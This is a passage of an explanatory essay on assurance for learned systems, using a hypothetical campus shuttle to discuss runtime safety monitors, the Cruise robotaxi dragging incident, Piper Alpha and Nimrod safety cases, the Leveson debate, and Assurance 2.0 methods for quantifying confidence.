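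Many monitors have this weakness because they reuse the learned system's perception. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five traffic rules to a learned driving system, including an RSS-style stopping distance. In simulated tests with unusual situations, the rules raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The rules rely on the network they check for information about the scene. A separate radar check can detect solid objects that the network doesn't recognise, but only near the network's planned path.

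The lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues is more independent. It detects objects by shape alone, without classifying them, and its method provably detects any object above a minimum height, which increases with distance. With invented values, the monitor might be guaranteed to detect anything taller than 10 cm plus 2.5 cm for every metre of distance. It would then be guaranteed to detect a fallen cyclist 30 cm high only within 8 m, so the shuttle would have to stay below about 6.2 m/s, a limit that is easy to enforce.

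Bansal and colleagues also specify which learned outputs such a monitor may use. They forbid anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one error could then cause both the detector and the monitor to fail. They allow the lane markings detected by the learned system, which they treat as independent of obstacle detection. This seems too permissive, since the same network produces both outputs in their experiment, and low sun could degrade both at once.

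Independent sensors don't help if the monitor guards the wrong thing. In six of 624 attempts with the robot arm, the software that named the hazard chose a plausible but wrong description, so the filter protected a different object. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026) therefore want perception components to report "unknown" when they are unsure, so that a monitor doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

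### A wrong physical model

In 2026 experiments, Jäger and colleagues showed how much a monitor depends on its model of the machine. They reversed a wheeled robot's steering commands to imitate a faulty controller, and required the monitor and backup controller to keep the robot within 1 m of its path. The monitor predicted one 0.05 s step ahead.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs and deviated by at most 0.98 m. In a more realistic simulation that added wheel slip and sensor noise, it deviated by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the deviation reached 11.4 m.

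The researchers then made the monitor look further ahead, so that the backup controller took over sooner. These are the totals for the real robot on circular paths:

| Prediction | Interventions | Deviations beyond 1 m | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Looking 0.75 s ahead solved the problem in these tests, but the researchers found that value by trial and error. The proof that the robot stays within 1 m assumes no wheel slip. For the real robot, whose wheels can slip, the evidence is useful but much weaker than a proof. There were 70 interventions without a violation, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 4% per intervention.

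They also used the monitor to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban test track with a prediction of 0.6 s, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 m, and the backup controller took over about once per run for roughly a second. The network evidently drove well on this track, so the test is better evidence of how rarely the monitor interfered than of how much harm it prevented.

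Delays can also make a monitor fail. *Layered Safety* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot by rolling balls at it. One filter planned ahead but updated its commands slowly, and it failed all ten trials of one test. Combining it with a faster filter gave the best overall results.

### Needless interventions

A monitor that stops the shuttle too often can make it useless. In the driving experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the obstacle in the next lane posed no danger to the car, yet the monitor let the car complete only one route in ten. Once the monitor could use the lane markings, the car completed seven in ten, because it usually just eased off the accelerator. In a separate simulation, the monitor alerted the driving software to the obstacle early enough for the software to plan a way around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

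Needless stops can also injure people. Suppose the shuttles brake hard for no reason once every 100 km. The fleet drives 500,000 km a year, so that makes 5,000 hard stops. If one in 50,000 seriously injures a standing passenger, the rate is 0.1 injuries a year, or two per 10 million km. Even without counting collisions, this is twice the university's target.

The developers could reduce these stops by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real dangers. Better information reduces this trade-off, as the lane markings did, though the monitor then relies on more components that could fail. Driving more slowly also helps, because a shorter stopping distance means fewer people are close enough to trigger the brakes.

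### The Cruise pullover of October 2023

A backup action can do harm even if the software carries it out as designed. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes the best-known case, drawing mainly on an external investigation that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About 0.05 s after stopping, it started to pull over. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet, until the software detected that the wheels were slipping and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

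*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the pullover was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, and the software misclassified this frontal collision as one. It had lost track of the pedestrian during the first crash. A side camera showed her legs, but the software didn't recognise them.

Koopman suggests that the immediate pullover may have been a response to public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor scrape, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check that. The car sent a request for help to Cruise's remote staff but didn't wait for an answer.

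A better detector might have prevented the dragging, but a simpler rule would have prevented it without one. Koopman argues that the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Waiting may block an ambulance for a few minutes, but that drawback, though real, does not seem to justify moving while somebody might be trapped.

The shuttle's developers could adopt a stricter version, in which the brakes stay on after any contact until the remote operator releases them. The operator would need live pictures from around and beneath the shuttle, not just the detector's "path clear" message.

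## How an assurance case is built

The campus shuttle now has a risk register, operating limits, a monitor and a rule that keeps the brakes on after any contact. Someone at the university still has to decide whether these measures together make the shuttle safe enough. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

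### From rules to arguments

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. An accident in another industry later made them far more common.

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. One shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. A rule requiring every platform to have fire pumps would not have helped, because Piper Alpha had them. The crew had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water, and nobody managed to start them.

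The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Its 1990 report found that complying with detailed regulations "was not sufficient to ensure safety", as *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) puts it. Since the early 1990s, operators of British offshore installations have had to write safety cases, which the regulator examines.

A prescriptive rule for the shuttle might demand two independent brake circuits. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to show that the shuttle can stop in time, but chooses how to achieve this. Kelly (2003) describes the change as a shift of responsibility back to developers and operators. But goals never completely replaced fixed rules. Wilkinson, who spent the 1990s regulating offshore oil for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points out in *Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen recommended using both together.

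### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians 20 m away". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a record of 300 tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that links the two. Here the rule might be that the tests resemble real encounters on campus, so the result should hold for those encounters too.

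Authors can easily leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues criticise a draft case for an advanced AI model in which evidence sits directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader can check the evidence but can't see why it is supposed to be enough to support the claim.

A safety case also needs context, which defines what its claims cover. "The shuttle is safe" means little until the authors say where, in what weather and with which software version. Assumptions are statements the authors rely on but don't prove in the case.

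### Part of the shuttle's safety case

The fragment below covers collisions with pedestrians, using invented figures. The right-hand column marks where the step to the claim above depends on judgement.

| Part | Content | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | With software version 4, the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers within its operational design domain (ODD) | |
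| Context | The table of ODD limits; "acceptably safe" means at most one serious injury per 10 million km | Is this figure acceptable, and to whom? |
| Assumption | When it isn't raining, the shuttle can brake at 4 m/s² | Does this hold all year? |
| Argument for the main claim | The shuttle hits a pedestrian only if the detector and the monitor both fail, or if it drives in conditions where neither works | Are there other ways to hit somebody? Do the two fail independently? |
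| Subclaim: detector | It misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 20 m | Is a miss rate at 20 m the right measure? |
| Subclaim: monitor | Using its own lidar, it fails to stop the shuttle in time in fewer than 1% of dangerous encounters | Which encounters count, if people can step out at 6 m? |
| Subclaim: operators | They take the shuttle out of service when the morning inspection finds snow, ice or standing water | Will they still do this on an exam day? |
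| Argument for the detector subclaim | Staged encounters resemble real ones, so the miss rate carries over | Do staff and dummies in June represent students in November? |
| Evidence for the detector subclaim | 300 staged encounters at 20 m without a miss | Did the testers record every miss, including brief ones? |

The step from test results to a miss rate is almost entirely arithmetic. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a missed pedestrian support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This result covers only encounters like those in the test, so extending it to pedestrians in general takes judgement.

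The most important judgement is probably that the detector and the monitor fail independently. Suppose the shuttle has 5,000 encounters per 10 million km in which it would hit somebody if neither device responded. If each device fails in 1% of these encounters, independently of the other, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 0.5 of them. That uses up half the target if every collision causes a serious injury. But if the camera and the lidar sit behind the same window, and dirt on it makes both fail in one encounter out of 200, there will be at least 25 collisions, even though each device would still meet its own subclaim.

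The main claim also needs branches for other hazards, such as passengers falling when the shuttle brakes hard. These branches have to share what remains of the target.

### Two notations

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described everyday arguments as data that support a claim through a "warrant", the reason the data support the claim. Researchers at the University of York tried to apply this model directly to industrial safety cases in the early 1990s. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study for the British assessment of university research, explains that industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones. The result was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now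 defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The consultancy Adelard developed the main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

| Part | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | Ellipse |
| Argument | "Strategy", a parallelogram | Rounded box |
| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | Rectangle |
| Context | Rounded box | No basic symbol; authors put it in the claim or a note |
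| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | No basic symbol |

GSN arrows run down from each claim to its support, whereas CAE arrows run up from the evidence. More importantly, GSN lets authors connect a claim to its evidence without a strategy. CAE puts an argument between the two, so authors are less likely to leave out the reasoning. GSN is better at showing context and assumptions, such as the one about the shuttle's brakes. The choice of notation matters less than whether the authors fill in all the parts, and neither notation provides a way to check whether what they write is true.

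### Starting the argument early

Many teams write the safety case after they have finished the design and the tests. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) finds this "wrapping up" view widespread in the car industry. Teams that work this way tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have. If the shuttle's developers had data from 300 encounters in good light and wrote the argument afterwards, they would be tempted to treat lighting as unimportant.

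Loba and colleagues instead want developers to write a first argument at the concept stage and revise it as the design changes. Drafting the fragment above at that stage would have led developers to consider the shared window when moving the lidar still cost nothing. Kelly proposed a similar sequence decades ago, with a preliminary case after the requirements are defined, an interim one after the first design and tests, and an operational one before the system enters service.

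Feakins and colleagues argue that the case should then continue until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they passed their final tests.

### Tracing a hazard into the training data

Developers of conventional software can connect a safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network has no such lines. AMLAS, the York guidance on assuring machine learning, connects the requirement to the developers' decisions about data, training and testing instead. It has six stages, and each produces evidence and part of the argument. For the student who crouches in front of the waiting shuttle, the stages might look like this:

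| AMLAS stage | What the developers do about the crouching student |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Take the hazard from row 17 of the risk register and decide what the detector must contribute |
| Safety requirements | Require the detector to miss at most 1% of people crouching within 3 m of the shuttle |
| Data | Specify how many images of crouching people they need, with which clothing, bags and light, and check the labels |
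| Training | Choose between candidate networks by their miss rate for crouching people as well as their average |
| Verification | Have a separate team test the network on images that its developers have never seen |
| Deployment | Repeat the tests in the shuttle, with its own camera and computer |

In the earlier trials, the detector missed 10 of 100 crouching dummies. A team that looked only at the average detection rate could easily overlook this weakness. If the detector misses ten people in a test set of 10,000, it finds 99.9% of them. But if the set includes only 50 crouching people and all ten misses are among them, it misses one crouching person in five. If there is a requirement for crouching people, the team must check those 50 separately.

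After an accident, investigators can also use the trace to see whether the requirement was missing, the data were poor or the network failed despite good data. Developers still have to work out which requirements to write. If nobody thinks of sledges, they can follow AMLAS and document the network well without ever training or testing it on images of sledges. Someone also has to judge how many images of rucksacks are enough, since no formula gives the number.

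### Arguments for the whole vehicle

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products from 2020, applies to the whole system. It requires developers to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular sensors or tests. It lists many topics that the case has to address and common mistakes, and developers must give reasons if they consider a topic irrelevant. They also have to choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that show whether the claims still hold in use.

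The lists are a memory aid and would probably prompt the shuttle's developers to think about people in unusual postures, but they can't include everything either. Loba and colleagues cite other researchers who compared two standards. Those researchers think developers can take the car standard ISO 26262 to mean that the safety case is completed just before release. They read UL 4600 as making the case the basis for developing the product.

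An assurance case can show that a vehicle meets its overall safety target even if the vehicle is unfair to some people. In the minibus example, the shuttle cut total injuries but doubled the risk to cyclists. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that is meant to bring such effects into the case. "Balanced" means that the case deals with safety alongside other ethical matters, such as fairness and privacy. "Integrated" means that it connects these with the technical argument, and "grounded" means that it follows established safety practice, such as putting more effort into greater risks.

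In this scheme, AMLAS covers the learned component, another York method covers the whole autonomous system, and an argument about ethics sits above both. The university would have to defend the extra risk to cyclists openly or reduce it. The scheme makes the trade-off visible but doesn't determine how many bruised passengers would outweigh one injured cyclist.

The template library of Lee and colleagues, from January 2026, helps authors with the form of the argument. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into four patterns for problems that AI makes common:

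- **Discovery:** developers learn what a system can do only by testing it after training.
- **No agreed right answer:** they compare the system with what it replaces, because nobody can score its outputs directly.
- **Constant change:** they work out which claims a new version affects and renew the evidence for those.
- **Thresholds:** they fix in advance which results would lead them to accept or reject the risk.

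The pattern for constant change is the most useful for the shuttle because its developer updates the software every month. An update to the detector would require rechecking the detector subclaim and the judgement that the detector and monitor fail independently, but not the subclaim about the operators. Lee and colleagues test their approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, but one case study is limited evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also report that organisations have rarely been seen to reuse earlier patterns. A template can also make a weak argument look complete because every box is filled in.

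### What outsiders can challenge

The shuttle's case assumes that it can brake at 4 m/s² whenever it isn't raining. A groundskeeper who reads this line may know that leaves stay wet for days under the lime trees in November. On wet leaves the shuttle brakes at 1.6 m/s² and needs 24 m to stop. The ODD excludes snow, ice and standing water, but not wet leaves. The groundskeeper doesn't need to understand neural networks to find this mistake. It would have been much harder to notice in a test report that gave only a stopping distance of 12 m.

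This is the best reason to write a safety case, but it holds only if people like the groundskeeper can read the case and someone has to answer their objections. Many developers keep the details secret for commercial reasons, so only the regulator and a few assessors can object.

Safety cases also suit new designs. No traffic law specifies how a lidar monitor should supervise a learned detector, and writing one could take years, by which time the design may have changed. Wilkinson makes the same point about offshore oil, where rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology and even similar platforms have different equipment. With a safety case, the developer can use a new design without waiting for a rule if the argument for it is good enough, but the regulator must be able to recognise a bad argument.

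### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 °C, in a part of the fuselage where neither the crew nor an automatic system could put out a fire.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later described that case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturers took four years over it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few there knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40% of the risks in it were still open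 or had no proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

This could happen without dishonesty. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review as blaming a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft was ageing and had a history of fuel leaks, and the air force had begun to use it more heavily. Its record of successful flights came from easier conditions than those the safety case was supposed to cover.

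Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were so long and obscure that minor hazards hid the major ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. Some contained GSN diagrams several yards long. Haddon-Cave warned that a diagram with "the system is safe" at the top can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its authors look for whatever supports that claim.

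### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks such failures are to be expected because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and seek out evidence for what one already believes or wants to show. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) examined the approach after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, when many people recommended it for the United States. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) summarised the arguments against it and added that reviewers have the same bias as authors.

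Leveson's practical objections are at least as strong. If developers can choose any form of argument, regulators must be able to assess every form. One European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. He had no answer when asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable.

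Good reviews also take many people. By Leveson's figures, about 100 specialists in Norway oversaw 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. Leveson expects that a safety case regime with so few reviewers would end up providing no real oversight. Some American companies seemed to favour safety cases for that reason, hoping to escape strict procedures.

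### The defenders' replies

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says British and Australian regulators challenge each offshore case rigorously for that reason. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list that also includes Leveson, reports no systematic bias among assessors and mentions companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. This is one person's experience, and people are poor at noticing a bias they share. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of confirmation bias.

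Leveson also points out how hard it is to provide evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson agrees but says prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they amount to a claim that whoever follows them will be safe.

Defenders also say that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example and that other safety cases need not share its faults. Haddon-Cave largely agrees, calling safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. The review recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The British Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, and its guidance still uses the old one.

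I think Leveson is right that somebody who has to show that the shuttle is safe will probably not look for wet leaves, but the defenders are right that the same document is useful to a person whose job is to attack it. Newer methods such as Assurance 2.0 make criticism part of the case by requiring authors to record defeaters. Finding a qualified reviewer is still a problem, and it may be worse for AI, because a reviewer of the shuttle's case has to understand both braking and machine learning. A university without such a person would do better to keep some fixed rules, such as a speed limit, that it can check without judging an argument.

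### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nobody has shown that assurance cases are effective. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of such cases "poor". In the main study they discuss, Rinehart and colleagues (2017) reviewed published literature and conducted interviews to examine how effective assurance cases are. They could collect mostly people's opinions of their own methods, because the literature contained very little systematic measurement.

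Other studies have similar limits. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions about safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who found the cases helpful for communication between specialists but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. These findings make it plausible that safety cases help, but none of them is a measurement of accidents.

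Accident statistics don't settle the matter either. Leveson wrote in 2011 that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that the paper gives no source for this and that North Sea data don't support it. But his data start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't show whether it made a difference. Leveson also notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that fixed rules are easier to write for a few similar submarines than for hundreds of different oil installations. Leveson elsewhere calls it "dicey at best" to connect countries' accident rates with how they regulate safety, and the same caution seems to apply to comparing industries.

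Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which settings. A safety case always costs money that could pay for other safety work, so it can do harm even if everything in it is correct. They propose comparing rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour. For instance, if writing a case helps engineers understand their system, software that generates the argument automatically could remove some of that benefit.

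The shuttle's developers could test a small part of this by recording every design change they made because of the argument, such as moving the lidar to its own window. Having no changes to record after a year of work would strongly suggest that they had produced another Nimrod safety case, though a long list would not prove that the shuttle has fewer accidents.

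## Measuring the doubt left in an assurance case

Nearly every line of the shuttle's safety case depends on a judgement that could be wrong. Before the university lets passengers on board, it needs some idea of how much doubt remains in the whole case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one of the most developed methods for assessing that doubt, called Assurance 2.0.

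### Deductive steps and side-claims

Assurance 2.0 has a demanding standard called indefeasibility. The people building a case must consider every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Small doubts may stay if they have identified them and have good reason to think they don't matter.

The assessment starts with the logic of the argument. A step is deductive if the upper claim must be true whenever the claims below it are true. One step in the shuttle's case is not deductive, because low failure rates for the detector and the monitor don't guarantee that the two rarely fail together. The case therefore needs a "side-claim" that the two fail independently. The limit on collisions then follows by arithmetic.

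Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this because if a step shows only that its conclusion is likely, the step either contains a mistake or lacks a claim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The side-claim states the doubtful assumption explicitly so that a critic can challenge it, for instance by pointing out that the camera and the lidar share a window. Adding it doesn't make the shuttle safer.

### What the evidence adds

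Logic can't settle how far test results support a claim. Assurance 2.0 therefore separates the measurement from the conclusion it is meant to support. For the shuttle, the measurement is that the detector found the pedestrian in all 300 staged encounters at 20 m, and the desired conclusion is that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians on campus.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald realised that US Army Air Force planes needed armour on their engines, even though planes returning from combat had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The holes had been counted only on planes that survived, and planes with badly damaged engines had not come back.

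Strong belief in a claim doesn't show that the evidence is good either, because the authors may have believed the claim all along. "Confirmation measures" isolate what the evidence adds. One of them, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false:

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

Suppose a good detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians and a bad one misses 2%. The good one has a 74% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss, and the bad one has a 0.23% chance. A run with no misses is about 320 times as likely with the good detector, so the measure, which is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 2.5, indicating strong evidence.

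Suppose the bad detector fails only when the sun is low, and the testers worked around midday in June. It would do as well in these tests as the good one, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The 300 encounters don't help the team tell which detector the shuttle has, and neither would another 300 at midday. The team needs a test that would be unlikely to come out clean if the claim were false, such as one in low sun.

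Experts have to estimate these probabilities, and Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold for passing. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an argument that a general-purpose AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They presume that the right threshold depends on the system and how much harm it could do.

### One defeater from start to finish

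A critic can attack the detector claim with evidence that it is false, such as a video of the detector missing somebody. The critic can also question the evidence for the claim, perhaps because the testers ignored misses shorter than a second, or accept that evidence but deny that it supports the claim.

A lecturer who cycles to work does the last of these by pointing out that nobody has tested the shuttle with the sun shining straight down the road into its camera, as it does at 8:30 in November.

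The authors add this defeater to the case and link it to the detector claim. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, that claim then counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe. The main claim wouldn't count as false even if the lecturer were right, because the monitor might still stop the shuttle in time.

The team stages 100 encounters in low sun, and the detector misses nine people. This sustains the defeater, so the developers have to change the shuttle, the argument or both. If the detector had found everyone in a large enough test, the team would have refuted the defeater and kept it on record for anyone who later raises the same doubt.

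They add a second camera with a different exposure and retrain the network on images with low sun. In 300 new low-sun encounters, the detector misses nobody. The assurance case now lists the defeater as addressed and describes both the problem and the repair. Without that record, later readers would see only the repaired argument and might not understand the lecturer's objection.

### Accepting a residual doubt

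After rain, low sun also reflects off the wet road and might blind both cameras. These conditions last only minutes, and the team records 14 encounters, with no misses. This result rules out only miss rates above about 20%, so the team can neither confirm nor refute the doubt.

It can accept the doubt as residual if the risk is small enough, given how likely the problem is and its worst possible consequences. Suppose these conditions cover 0.1% of the driving and, at worst, the detector then misses everybody. Five of the shuttle's 5,000 dangerous encounters per 10 million km would happen in the glare. If glare doesn't affect the lidar, the monitor fails in 1% of those five, resulting in 0.05 serious injuries per 10 million km, or 5% of the target.

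Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a minor doubt, meaning one that is acceptable by itself but could add up with others. They write of such doubts that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Even ten would be too many for the shuttle, because ordinary failures of the detector and monitor already use up half of the target, and ten doubts of this size would use up the rest, leaving nothing for other hazards. A doubt that is too large by itself doesn't count as residual, and the developers have to remove or reduce it. Some doubts are so trivial that even a large number of them wouldn't matter.

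Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, consider it crucial that people make these judgements consciously and record them in the case. The entry for the glare might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Low sun on a wet road may blind both cameras |
| Claim affected | The detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 20 m |
| Investigation | 14 encounters, no misses; too few to refute the doubt |
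| Likelihood | 0.1% of driving |
| Worst case | The detector misses everybody; 0.05 serious injuries per 10 million km |
| Reason for accepting | The lidar monitor doesn't use the cameras |
| Similar doubts already accepted | Three, with a total of 0.12 serious injuries per 10 million km |
| Accepted by | Head of campus transport |
| Reopen if | The detector misses anybody in glare, or the developer changes the cameras or the lidar |

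The last two fields aren't part of Assurance 2.0, but without them an accepted doubt can easily become a forgotten one.

### The arithmetic of confidence

A university board with dozens of these records may want a single figure. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) support the use of numbers with the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed partly because people had interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently. Their example against numbers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers had relied on numerical estimates of risk that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold.

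The simplest calculation treats confidence in each part of an argument as a probability and multiplies the probabilities. It assumes that the parts are independent and that all must hold. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubt in each part (one minus the confidence) and subtracts the total from one.

Barrett and colleagues tried both on a small fragment of the cyberattack case. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The three supporting claims are that the developer detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within five and switches the model off within one more. Each has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. Another side-claim is that the three activities follow each other without delay. In total, seven parts need a probability.

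| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Product | Sum-of-doubts bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in the fragment, the developer therefore needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, because some parts are predictions about people, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. A full case has many more parts, and if it had 50, the developer would need 99.9% confidence in each.

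Measuring doubt also requires someone to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini to play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The instances estimated a 69% probability that "serious attacks may stay undisclosed", and ten repeated runs varied by only about 5 percentage points. This low variation shows that the method is reproducible, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of one model probably share blind spots.

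### Dependence and diverse arguments

Multiplying the confidence in each part gives the wrong overall confidence if the parts are not independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% still gives a valid lower bound, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. With seven parts at 95%, the bound is 65%. Overall confidence is this low only if no two parts are ever false together. At the other extreme, all seven might depend on whether one manager told the truth. They would then be true or false together, and overall confidence would be 95%.

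A shared cause of failure therefore raises confidence when every part must hold, but lowers it when one argument is meant to back up another. Suppose tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover code that should never run), and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence in the claim rises to 99.5%. If they would fail for the same reason, confidence stays at 95%.

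This example comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence in the side-claim that the two arguments are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the tests alone. That can't be right, because the tests are still good evidence even if the analysis duplicates them. A better estimate would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

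They also calculate what the same three claims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, would contribute under different assumptions:

| How the three claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and no two doubts come true together | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | 85% |
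| Each supports the whole claim, but for the same reasons | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters far more than a few percentage points in any one claim. It is a judgement about how the world works and can't be checked with the arithmetic.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for every step, but stopped because both give very low results and largely ignore the argument's structure. With the product, deleting a piece of evidence and the claims above it can raise the result. They still consider the product correct for chains like the one in the cyberattack case, where the developer can't respond to an attack without first detecting it. The 99.3% figure therefore seems right for that fragment, but it doesn't apply to every argument with seven parts.

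### Counterexamples to published methods

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published ways of calculating confidence. Most proposals came with one example that gave a plausible answer, and only two had any empirical assessment. When Graydon and Holloway varied the examples, nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers.

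In one example, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list, so a lot depends on whether the list is complete. The table compares the published method with the calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, published method | Confidence in safety, new calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
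| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

With the published method, near-certainty that the list is incomplete hardly affects confidence in safety.

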